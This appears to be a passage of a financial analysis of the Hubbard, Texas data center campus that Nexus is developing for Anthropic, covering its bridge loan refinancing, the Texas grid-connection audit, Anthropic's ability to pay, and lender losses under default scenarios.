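The banks that lent to Nexus meant to pass the debt on to investors within months, reportedly by selling $5 billion to $7 billion of high-yield bonds in September 2026. On October 28, Bloomberg reported that the banks had delayed the sale and might stagger it over the next year. In early December there was still no sign that Nexus had sold any bonds.

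In August, Texas froze new grid connections for data centers. The freeze probably doesn't apply to a campus with its own power plant, but it may still have made investors wary. Some investors were already asking for more interest on AI-related debt.

### Why banks make loans they don't want to keep

A bank charges a fee to make a bridge loan and collects interest while it holds the loan. When the borrower later sells bonds, the same bank usually arranges the sale for a second fee. The Hubbard fees are private, but a 1.5% fee on the $14 billion bridge loan would earn the banks $210 million before interest.

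Holding the loan for longer is less attractive to a bank. Regulators make banks fund part of every loan with shareholders' money, and a bank that is repaid after a year can use that money for another loan and earn another fee. Insurers and bond funds don't need their money back so soon, so they are better suited to holding long-term debt.

A bank risks being stuck with a loan it can sell only at a loss. If the bridge loan had two years left and investors wanted one percentage point a year more than it paid, they would offer only about 98.2 cents on the dollar. Selling $14 billion of debt at that price would lose the banks about $250 million, more than the fee in the example above.

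Other banks, though, have already offloaded more than $50 billion of loans tied to data centers leased by Oracle, according to Boolchandani. Loans of this kind vary a lot in length. Project Finance International's *DC deals go short* noted that banks need to be repaid whether that takes one year or six, and that one Oracle deal might run for up to six years.

In early August the Financial Times reported that the banks meant to "offload" $15 billion of the Hubbard debt. The banks were not reacting to the Texas freeze, because the plan to refinance in the fall, which Octus reported in July, was older than the freeze. The two stories could seem connected because *8.5.26*, a daily list of industry headlines, carried them together (datacenterfervor, 2026).

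### The plan for September

A sale of $5 billion to $7 billion would have replaced about a third to a half of the bridge loan. Later bond sales or longer-term loans would have had to replace the rest, so the banks probably never expected to replace the whole loan at once. Even the first sale would have been large compared with the Google-backed bond sales described earlier, the biggest of which, for Meridian Arc, raised $5.7 billion.

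Nexus also needed a credit rating before it could sell the bonds. To rate bonds like these, an agency has to study the lease, Google's guarantee, the construction contracts and the gas supply. The banks may have signed the loan as late as mid-August, which would have left about six weeks until the end of September. The agencies could have started earlier, but the schedule was tight for a developer that had never been rated. By August 19, Bloomberg's source said only that Nexus might sell bonds later in the year, as Dina relayed.

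The refinancing was also less urgent than the plan suggests. The banks meant to refinance the loan once Nexus had drawn it, and by September Nexus had probably drawn only a small part.

### What Governor Abbott ordered

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott wrote to the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's electricity companies, and to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the main grid. He told them to carry out a "comprehensive verification and audit" of all data centers going through ERCOT's connection process, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). No project in that process can move forward until they finish the audit, and they must refuse to connect any project that breaks the rules.

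Abbott's stated reason was the size of the queue to connect to the grid. Companies had asked to connect about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met, and data centers accounted for about 90% of that. Experts told Utility Dive that much of the requested capacity may be speculative or counted twice.

The commission and ERCOT must ask about each project's owners, public subsidies, electricity and water use, and effect on neighbors, as well as how much of its own power it will generate.

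Abbott's letter contains no timetable, and ERCOT expected the work to take several months but less than nine, according to *What Gov. Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (Lauterbach and Whitehouse, 2026), a briefing by lawyers at the firm Gibson Dunn. ERCOT then set a target of December 10 for its report, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026).

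The commission excused ERCOT from an August 7 deadline for sorting the first group of large projects, known as Batch Zero. ERCOT has also said it will miss the April 9, 2027 date for its study of how to connect them. Some projects will therefore keep waiting long after the audit ends.

About 300 data centers of 75 megawatts or more are in Batch Zero. ERCOT is also questioning data centers and cryptocurrency sites as small as 25 megawatts about their effects on local communities.

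### Does the order cover Hubbard?

The audit can delay projects that are already under construction. Utility Dive reported that the audit also held up 17 large projects, mostly data centers, that had passed every earlier stage and needed only ERCOT's permission to switch on.

Hubbard's power plant probably protects it from Abbott's order, which restricts grid connections and "is not a moratorium on data center development", as Lauterbach and Whitehouse put it. The law firm Foley's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) says that projects using only on-site generation, with no connection through ERCOT, may fall outside the order, though Abbott's announcement does not explicitly exempt off-grid sites. Private gas plants built for data centers never enter ERCOT's queue of proposed power plants, according to the University of Houston Law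 Center's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede*.

Hubbard may not be completely off the grid. AI Directory, a listings site, says the campus would still have a grid connection, though not as its main source of power. The listing is weak evidence, because other accounts of the campus don't mention a connection. The planned 1.6-gigawatt plant also looks big enough to run the campus on its own, with spare engines.

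If Nexus wants a grid connection as a backup, the order could delay the backup without stopping the campus. ERCOT has a category for large users that generate their own power and limit what they take from the grid. According to ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page, companies had to submit the form for this category by July 10 to join Batch Zero. If Nexus applied, its connection is waiting for the audit; otherwise, a large connection would probably have to wait for a later batch.

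The HoldCo investors' behavior is better evidence than any of this. Eagle Point announced on August 19, sixteen days after the order, that their loan had closed. The investors would lose money before the banks if the state stopped the campus, so they had strong reason to have their lawyers read Abbott's letter before closing. They may already have been legally committed, but an order that plainly blocked the project would surely have given them a way out.

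### Why bond investors might hesitate anyway

Someone who buys a five-year bond has to consider how Texas law might change before it matures. The state legislature meets in January 2027, and Troutman, another law firm, expects the commission to ask it for more authority over data centers. Abbott wants new laws on water-efficient cooling, reporting of electricity and water use, and protection for local communities, according to DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026). Legislators could apply all of these to an off-grid campus.

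Abbott also wants to repeal certain tax exemptions. Texas exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on much of their equipment, and DLA Piper puts the projected cost to the state at $3.3 billion for the 2028–2029 budget period, up from $14.6 million in 2014–2015. If Nexus is counting on the exemption for $4 billion of equipment it hasn't yet bought, losing it would add $250 million to its costs at the state's 6.25% sales tax rate. It isn't known whether Nexus qualifies, and legislators might well spare projects that have already started.

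Local consent is a more awkward subject for Nexus. In a television interview in late August, Abbott said that data center companies must "first get the approval of those in local communities" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Greg Abbott turned from data center ‘epicenter’ booster to skeptic*). Hill County had dropped its own moratorium only after a lawsuit. In July another developer, Diode, had abandoned a project in Henderson County, and Abbott welcomed the decision (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026, *East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott’s Standards*). But Diode's data center was only a proposal, and stopping a campus with buildings under way and $16 billion of financing would be a far bigger step.

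The freeze could also lower the value of the site if Anthropic left. A new tenant might want a grid connection as well as the gas plant. And without a connection, Nexus couldn't sell the plant's electricity while the buildings stood empty.

On the other hand, a campus that doesn't need the grid is worth more when its rivals can't get a grid connection. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the freeze put about 20% of planned American data center capacity at risk and could cost more than $8 billion by early 2027, according to Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*. If those projects are late, computing space will stay scarce and Nexus will find it easier to replace a tenant.

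Some of the stalled developers may build their own gas plants instead, which would put them in competition with Nexus for engines and fuel. *Data Center Moratorium Threats Cloud Energy Plays* (Scott, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus already warns of gas shortages, limited pipeline capacity and long waits for equipment. The freeze probably makes a finished campus in Hubbard more valuable, but bonds harder to sell until the terms of the new laws are known.

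Investors can also react badly to news that barely affects them. In December 2025, Oracle's shares fell after the investment firm Blue Owl, a longtime partner, stayed out of a Michigan data center whose financing was otherwise largely on track. Bloomberg Government's *Oracle-Blue Owl Decoupling Rattles Markets Ahead of Debt Deluge* (2025) concluded that "even the slightest hint of trouble" was enough to spook investors. A fund manager with plenty of other bonds to choose from might not have read far beyond the subtitle of Abbott's press release, "Audit Must Be Completed Before Any Data Center Project Moves Forward".

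### Was the bond market too weak?

The order alone can't easily explain the delay. It was public a month before the planned sale, and ERCOT had announced its December target by August 20. If the banks thought investors would wait for the audit, they could have given up on a September sale almost immediately. Yet in September Octus still listed the Nexus financing among the deals expected before the end of the year.

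Some evidence suggests that investors had become harder to please by then. Octus reported that JPMorgan was sounding out lenders on a deal that would partly pay for AI chips. The loan portion would probably carry an interest rate five percentage points above SOFR, and lenders would provide only 98 to 98.5 cents for each dollar the borrower had to repay. Lenders were worried about the terms and the borrower's history. Nexus has almost no history, which is also a drawback for lenders. The high rates on the Norwegian project's debt in October are also consistent with investors being harder to please.

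The amount of similar debt for sale was probably a bigger problem. Octus expected tens of billions of dollars of AI infrastructure debt that fall, including bonds to replace Crusoe's bridge loan. When so many borrowers seek money at once, investors can choose the deals that are easiest to understand. Many funds also limit how much of their lending can depend on a single company, and several of these projects depend on Anthropic or Google.

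The market was still open, however. *AI Infrastructure's Next Phase* (Vincent, 2026) described a week of billion-dollar financings at the start of October, and *Land & Expand* (Data Center Frontier, 2026) covered further data center deals in early December. In July, Octus said TeraWulf was expected to borrow roughly $3.5 billion for its Kentucky campus, and by early December TeraWulf was planning to sell about $5 billion of bonds. Its costs may have risen, but it would be unlikely to enlarge the sale that much if it expected nobody to buy.

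So a weak market explains at most half of what happened, though in a stronger one investors might have ignored the governor. They were still lending large sums to data centers, but were probably demanding higher returns for anything unusual, and Nexus was asking them to accept a first-time developer, an unfinished private power plant and a political fight in Texas.

Prices for this debt can move quickly. Treasury & Risk (2026) reported that bonds for a Nevada data center that Nvidia is expected to lease sold at a yield of 5.9% in February 2026, and that more sold at 6.74% in April. On a $6 billion sale, that difference would cost about $50 million a year. The banks may have judged that waiting would be cheaper than selling at September's prices.

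### What the delay costs

Construction can continue. The banks have presumably committed to lend the full amount of the bridge loan, so Nexus can keep drawing on it as long as it meets their conditions.

Waiting might save Nexus money at first, because a bond sale in September would have raised cash it didn't need yet. If Nexus had raised $3 billion more than it had drawn, paying 7% interest and earning 3.7% on the unused cash, the early sale would have cost it a net $99 million a year, or about $8 million a month.

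That advantage shrinks as Nexus draws more of the loan, and the risk of a higher interest rate remains. If rates on this kind of debt rose by one percentage point before Nexus replaced the full $14 billion, it would pay an extra $140 million a year. If the bridge loan's rate rises over time, a half-point increase on $10 billion of drawn debt would cost another $50 million a year.

The delay means the banks bear the construction risk, which Google's guarantee reportedly doesn't cover, for longer than they had hoped. They collect interest in the meantime, but each has less room to lend to the next project. Morgan Stanley also arranged the Crusoe loan, so it has to complete two large bond sales.

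Staggering the Hubbard sale would help with some of this. Investors could buy $3 billion of bonds at a time much more easily than $14 billion at once, and later buyers would see a campus closer to completion. But if the first bonds sold badly, buyers of the next ones would demand at least as much interest. The bondholders and the remaining banks would also have claims on the same campus, so they would need to agree in advance on who makes decisions after a default.

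### What happens as the loan nears its due date

The bridge loan's due date is not public. The table shows when the loan would come due at several possible lengths, assuming the banks signed in August 2026, and compares those dates with the completion dates Nexus gave the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation for its first two buildings.

| Length of the loan | Falls due | Buildings finished by then, if Nexus is on time |
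|---|---|---|
| 1 year | August 2027 | None |
| 18 months | February 2028 | Two, the second for about a month |
| 2 years | August 2028 | Two, the second for about seven months |

A finished building earns rent, and Google's guarantee should apply to it, so bonds would be much easier to sell after early 2028. A two-year loan would give Nexus time to wait for that, but a one-year loan would force it to refinance before construction is finished. Bloomberg's report of a sale staggered over the next year, until about October 2027, suggests that the banks don't intend to wait for finished buildings.

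If Nexus still couldn't sell enough bonds as the due date approached, the banks would most likely extend the loan in return for a fee and a higher interest rate. Some bridge loans convert automatically into longer loans for this reason. Nexus could also look for private lenders to take over part of the debt, or ask its owners for more money. If all of that failed, Nexus would default and the banks could seize the campus. Only a few companies in the world could use it, so the banks would surely try hard to avoid this outcome, which gives Nexus some bargaining power.

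As of early December 2026, Nexus had not announced a rating or a new date for the bond sale. ERCOT's report was due on December 10. Scott wrote in November that the governor-elect of Texas had called for a moratorium on new data centers, but did not name or quote the governor-elect. A ban on new projects might not affect one already under way.

TeraWulf's Kentucky bond sale should give a better idea of Nexus's chances. Those bonds rely on the same tenant and guarantor as Hubbard but aren't affected by the trouble in Texas. If they sell well and Nexus still can't find buyers, the problem is probably specific to Nexus or Texas. If investors demand a very high rate in Kentucky too, Nexus will probably have to pay at least as much.

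## Can Anthropic pay, and who loses if the plan fails?

Anthropic can very probably pay its rent in Hubbard for the first few years. It is much less certain that it could pay for 20 years, because it has committed about $900 billion to suppliers and landlords, far more than its customers have committed to spend with it. If the campus fails, Nexus's owners lose money first, then the HoldCo lenders, then the banks. Google's guarantee helps only with some kinds of failure.

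The figures for Anthropic come mainly from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, and from two November amendments. They are more reliable than most of what is known about Hubbard, because a company is legally liable for serious errors in its prospectus.

### What Anthropic earns

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times its revenue a year earlier, but its costs also grew quickly. The revenue and operating results below come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The computing costs come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). The first-quarter column shows first-half figures minus second-quarter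 figures.

| 2026, in billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure costs | 3.3 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice. Such short-notice computing power costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

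The second item favors Nexus's lenders. Hubbard is the kind of long-term capacity that should replace expensive short-term rentals, so Anthropic would have good reason to keep paying for it even while cutting other costs.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but almost all of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic's shares had become more valuable, so it had to record a higher value for notes that investors could exchange for shares (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash flow for the same six months at positive $3.9 billion.

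Hubbard's rent isn't public, but it can be roughly estimated from the Kentucky campus, where Anthropic will pay about $950 million a year for 401 megawatts. At the same price per megawatt, 600 megawatts in Hubbard would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or 2% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Electricity would add to that, and the campus may turn out larger, but Anthropic could easily afford this site. The danger to Hubbard's lenders comes from Anthropic's other spending commitments.

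### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Global Data Center Hub reported that, as of June 30, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet begun, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. They start between 2026 and 2028. Hubbard is probably among them, since the Financial Times had described the campus as leased in March. Twenty years of rent at Hubbard would be about $28 billion at the Kentucky price, or 9% of the total.

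Anthropic has purchase commitments as well as leases. In the November 2 amendment, it gave a combined total of $895.4 billion. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

About $213.8 billion of these commitments is in agreements that Anthropic can terminate or that depend on conditions that haven't been met, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). A lease on an unfinished campus could well be among them, but it isn't known whether Hubbard's is.

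Anthropic can cover the coming year. Sean calculated that at the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion, together about twice what it owed for the next 12 months. Its initial public offering in November then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Existing shareholders had also planned to sell shares in the offering, so some of that money may have gone to them.

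The following years will be harder to pay for. The remaining payments total about $381 billion for the 39 months from October 2027 to December 2030, or $117 billion a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing. To keep that share steady, it would need average revenue of about $200 billion a year over the period, three times its current rate. That requires growth of roughly 50% a year, far slower than Anthropic's recent growth but still extraordinary for a company of its size.

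Suppose instead that revenue stopped growing now. Anthropic's other cash costs are very roughly $23 billion a year, so it would run short by about $26 billion in the first year and $72 billion in each year after that. If it started with $200 billion in cash, it would run out around early 2030. This estimate is crude, because Anthropic would surely cut costs long before then and might also lose revenue. But it suggests that a default is unlikely before the first buildings open, and that the risk to Hubbard's lenders is much greater in the early 2030s, when five-year bonds sold in 2027 would come due.

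Anthropic might also find it harder to raise money when it needed more. Google has agreed to invest up to $40 billion but can tie $30 billion of that to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The targets are secret. If Anthropic's growth stalled, Google could presumably hold back much of the money.

### Will there be enough customers?

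One reason to think Anthropic can pay is that it has had more demand than it could serve. It wrote in its prospectus that "customer demand exceeds available compute" and that it had previously underestimated how much computing power it would need. The $5.0 billion it spent on short-term capacity supports this, since a company with idle computers wouldn't pay extra for more. In September, customers who had been with Anthropic a year earlier were also spending about nine times as much as they had then, and about 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over the previous year.

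If demand stays this strong, a finished campus in Hubbard will be valuable to Anthropic, and probably to other AI companies as well.

The case for caution is that Anthropic's customers can leave far more easily than Anthropic can leave its own contracts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or cancel with little or no notice. As of June, customers had contracted to buy only about $10.8 billion of future services, about 15% of what Anthropic must pay in the next year alone.

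The $10.8 billion understates likely sales, though. Anthropic earned $17.0 billion in the following three months, so most of its income comes from customers who keep buying without a long contract. Those customers could switch to a cheaper or better model within weeks, and Anthropic would still owe its landlords the same rent. To reduce this risk, Anthropic offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

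Anthropic's growth already appears to be slowing. Revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters, after rising 144% in the quarter before. Anthropic earned about $2.07 for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter, but only $1.72 in the third. Lower prices would reduce that margin further.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company plans for this by basing its commitments on a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects to do better about nine times out of ten. But Anthropic's leases that hadn't started grew more than sixfold over the next six months. Its revenue also rose sharply, so Anthropic may still be following this rule, but outsiders can't check without seeing the forecast.

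On balance, the evidence for strong demand is better, because it consists of money that customers have spent. But it covers only a short period, and lenders to a campus like Hubbard are betting that demand will last much longer.

### Twenty years of power

Some of Anthropic's agreements for power and data centers last 20 years, with payments that rise every year. Global Data Center Hub found "take-or-pay" terms in the prospectus, under which Anthropic pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. At some planned sites with their own gas-fired power plants, Anthropic must also pay the full cost of fuel, with no cap.

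Hubbard fits that last description, but the published accounts don't connect these terms to a particular campus. Anthropic named Fluidstack as one of its data center providers, and it may have similar arrangements at several sites. Nexus's lenders would certainly have wanted terms like these.

The fuel term could matter a lot, because each $1 increase in the gas price per million British thermal units (MMBtu) would cost about $45 million a year. A data center using 600 megawatts all year needs about 5.3 million megawatt-hours of electricity, and large gas engines burn roughly 8.5 MMBtu per megawatt-hour, so the campus would use about 45 million MMBtu a year. Anthropic would pay the increase under a full pass-through, but if the electricity price were fixed, Nexus would have to pay it out of the money meant for its lenders and owners.

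A 20-year power contract would also probably outlast several sets of chips, because Anthropic leases chips for about five years at a time. Global Data Center Hub argued that chip lenders can fall back on the chips, while lenders to a gas plant built for Anthropic have no such fallback. That seems a little too strong for Hubbard, where Nexus's engines could be moved and sold. But the engines are only part of the project's cost, and used engines are worth far less than a plant with a paying customer.

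### Who pays for the chips

Anthropic pays for its chips separately from the Hubbard campus. It leases TPUs from the company that Apollo and other investors finance with Broadcom's backing. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the chips are for data centers in several states, reportedly including Texas. Texas could mean Hubbard, but the Abernathy campus is also there.

Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's payments under five-year leases come to $125.2 billion before interest, or about $25 billion a year. That is much more than the rent on any one campus, and most of it is probably for chips.

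Broadcom has also agreed to let Anthropic put off some of its chip payments. Under an agreement that took effect on March 31, 2026, an Anthropic subsidiary can cover its quarterly lease fees to Broadcom with notes (promises to pay later) instead of cash. The limit is $42 billion. Notes normally carry 9% interest, which rises to 13% for any issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it in cash, so the interest compounds.

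For example, if Anthropic covered a $1 billion fee with a note and left it unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at 9% interest, or $1.90 billion at 13%. If it had issued the full $42 billion at 9%, the debt would grow by about $3.9 billion in the first year. It isn't clear how these notes relate to the leases from the company that Apollo finances.

Broadcom's notes help the lenders in Hubbard by leaving Anthropic with more cash for rent in the next few years, but they also add to Anthropic's debts. If Anthropic later went bankrupt, Broadcom could be claiming tens of billions of dollars at the same time as Anthropic's landlords.

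Separate ownership of the chips also puts Nexus's lenders at risk. After a default, the chips' owner could take them out of the Hubbard buildings and lease them to someone else, leaving the lenders with power, cooling and empty halls. Anthropic's strategy is to secure buildings early and commit to most of its chips later, so if a building is late, it shouldn't have to pay for many chips it has nowhere to put.

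### If construction runs late

Google's guarantee probably doesn't help if construction is late, because it reportedly takes effect only when the data center is finished. The contractors may pay first, since construction contracts often require them to pay for each day of delay. These payments are usually capped, and a contractor owes nothing if the delay wasn't its fault.

After that, Nexus's owners bear the cost. If Nexus had borrowed $15 billion at a hypothetical interest rate of 7%, a six-month delay would cost about $525 million in interest.

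Higher building costs could do more damage than a delay. If the work financed by the $15 billion cost 10% more than planned, Nexus would need another $1.5 billion, more than the entire HoldCo loan. The banks would probably rather lend some of it than own a half-built campus, but they would want to be repaid before the HoldCo investors. Eagle Point and its partners could then lose much of the value of their loan even if the campus eventually opened.

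Late delivery would also hurt Anthropic, which would have to do without the capacity or rent it elsewhere at short notice. It already pays heavily for such rentals.

A delay to one building needn't stop the whole campus. If the first building opened on time, its rent would cover some of the interest while Nexus finished the others. A delay to the power plant would be worse, because none of the buildings can run without electricity.

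### If Anthropic stops paying

Anthropic would probably give up other computing capacity before it missed rent in Hubbard. For example, it pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Canceling that agreement would save $15 billion a year, about ten times the estimated rent in Hubbard. So if Anthropic missed its rent, it would probably already be in serious trouble.

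If that happened after the campus opened, Google would pay first, up to the limit of its guarantee. The owners and HoldCo lenders could still lose their income immediately, because that limit may be only enough to cover running costs and senior debt.

If Anthropic defaulted, Google's guarantee would protect the banks, or the bondholders who had replaced them, for a limited time. Repaying $15 billion in equal installments over 20 years at 6% costs about $1.3 billion a year. If the guarantee were capped at $4 billion, the rough upper estimate from Alphabet's accounts, it would cover about three years of these payments, ignoring running costs. If the default came as soon as the campus opened, the senior lenders would still be owed about $13.7 billion when the guarantee ran out. It would mostly give them time to find another tenant.

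Bankruptcy might not end the lease. American law lets a bankrupt company cancel the leases it doesn't want and keep the others if it makes up the missed payments. Anthropic would still need computers to serve its customers, so it might well keep a working campus with its own power. If it canceled, the landlord could claim only one to three years' rent for the remaining term, depending on its length. The landlord would probably receive only part of that, because other creditors would have claims too.

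A default before the campus opened would be much worse for the banks. They would have an unfinished site and no tenant, and Google might owe nothing. But Anthropic should have the most cash during that period.

### If Nexus can't refinance

Google's guarantee wouldn't help if Anthropic paid its rent but Nexus couldn't replace the bridge loan. Higher interest would reduce the owners' income first. Suppose the campus earned $1.5 billion a year after running costs, and Nexus owed only interest on its $15 billion of senior debt while it looked for new lenders. At 7%, the interest would be $1.05 billion a year, leaving $450 million for the HoldCo lenders and owners. If the banks raised the rate to 9% in return for an extension, the interest would be $1.35 billion, leaving $150 million. The HoldCo lenders would be due $156 million at 12%, so they would be paid $6 million less than they were owed,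 and the owners would get nothing.

The banks would be earning more than before, though they would have $15 billion tied up for longer than they wanted. They could insist on a sale, but would probably prefer to wait as long as the rent kept coming. For them, this is the mildest of the three failures. It would become serious if the refinancing problem lasted into the 2030s and Anthropic's finances got worse in the meantime.

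### What a sale would recover

If waiting didn't work, the lenders could seize the campus and sell it. In the example below, which uses invented sale prices, Nexus has drawn all $15 billion of the senior debt and owes $1.3 billion on the HoldCo loan. To keep things simple, the example leaves out any payment from Google, unpaid interest and sale costs.

| Sale price | Banks receive | HoldCo lenders receive | Owners receive |
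|---|---|---|---|
| $18 billion | $15 billion (100%) | $1.3 billion (100%) | $1.7 billion |
| $15.8 billion | $15 billion (100%) | $0.8 billion (about 62%) | Nothing |
| $13 billion | $13 billion (about 87%) | Nothing | Nothing |

A fairly small drop in rent could make the difference between the last two rows. If buyers paid ten times the campus's yearly income after running costs, it would sell for $15.8 billion with an income of $1.58 billion and for $13 billion with an income of $1.3 billion. So if a new tenant's lower rent cut that income by 18%, the HoldCo lenders would go from recovering most of their money to losing all of it, and the banks would lose $2 billion. In an AI slump, buyers would probably also pay a lower multiple, which could add to the losses.

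If the sale took a year and the campus earned nothing in the meantime, interest at 7% would raise the banks' claim to $16.05 billion. A price of $15.8 billion would then repay the banks about 98% of that, and the HoldCo lenders would get nothing.

The two groups could therefore disagree about when to sell. If a buyer offered $15.8 billion, the banks would want to accept quickly, since a higher price would bring them nothing extra. The HoldCo lenders would rather wait for a better offer, because they would receive the next $500 million. The banks would normally decide, unless the HoldCo lenders had negotiated a right to buy out the senior debt or to keep up its payments themselves.

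A payment from Google would go to the senior lenders first. After the $13 billion sale, they would still be owed $2 billion. Google could cover that if Anthropic had defaulted and the guarantee was in force, but the HoldCo lenders would still get nothing.
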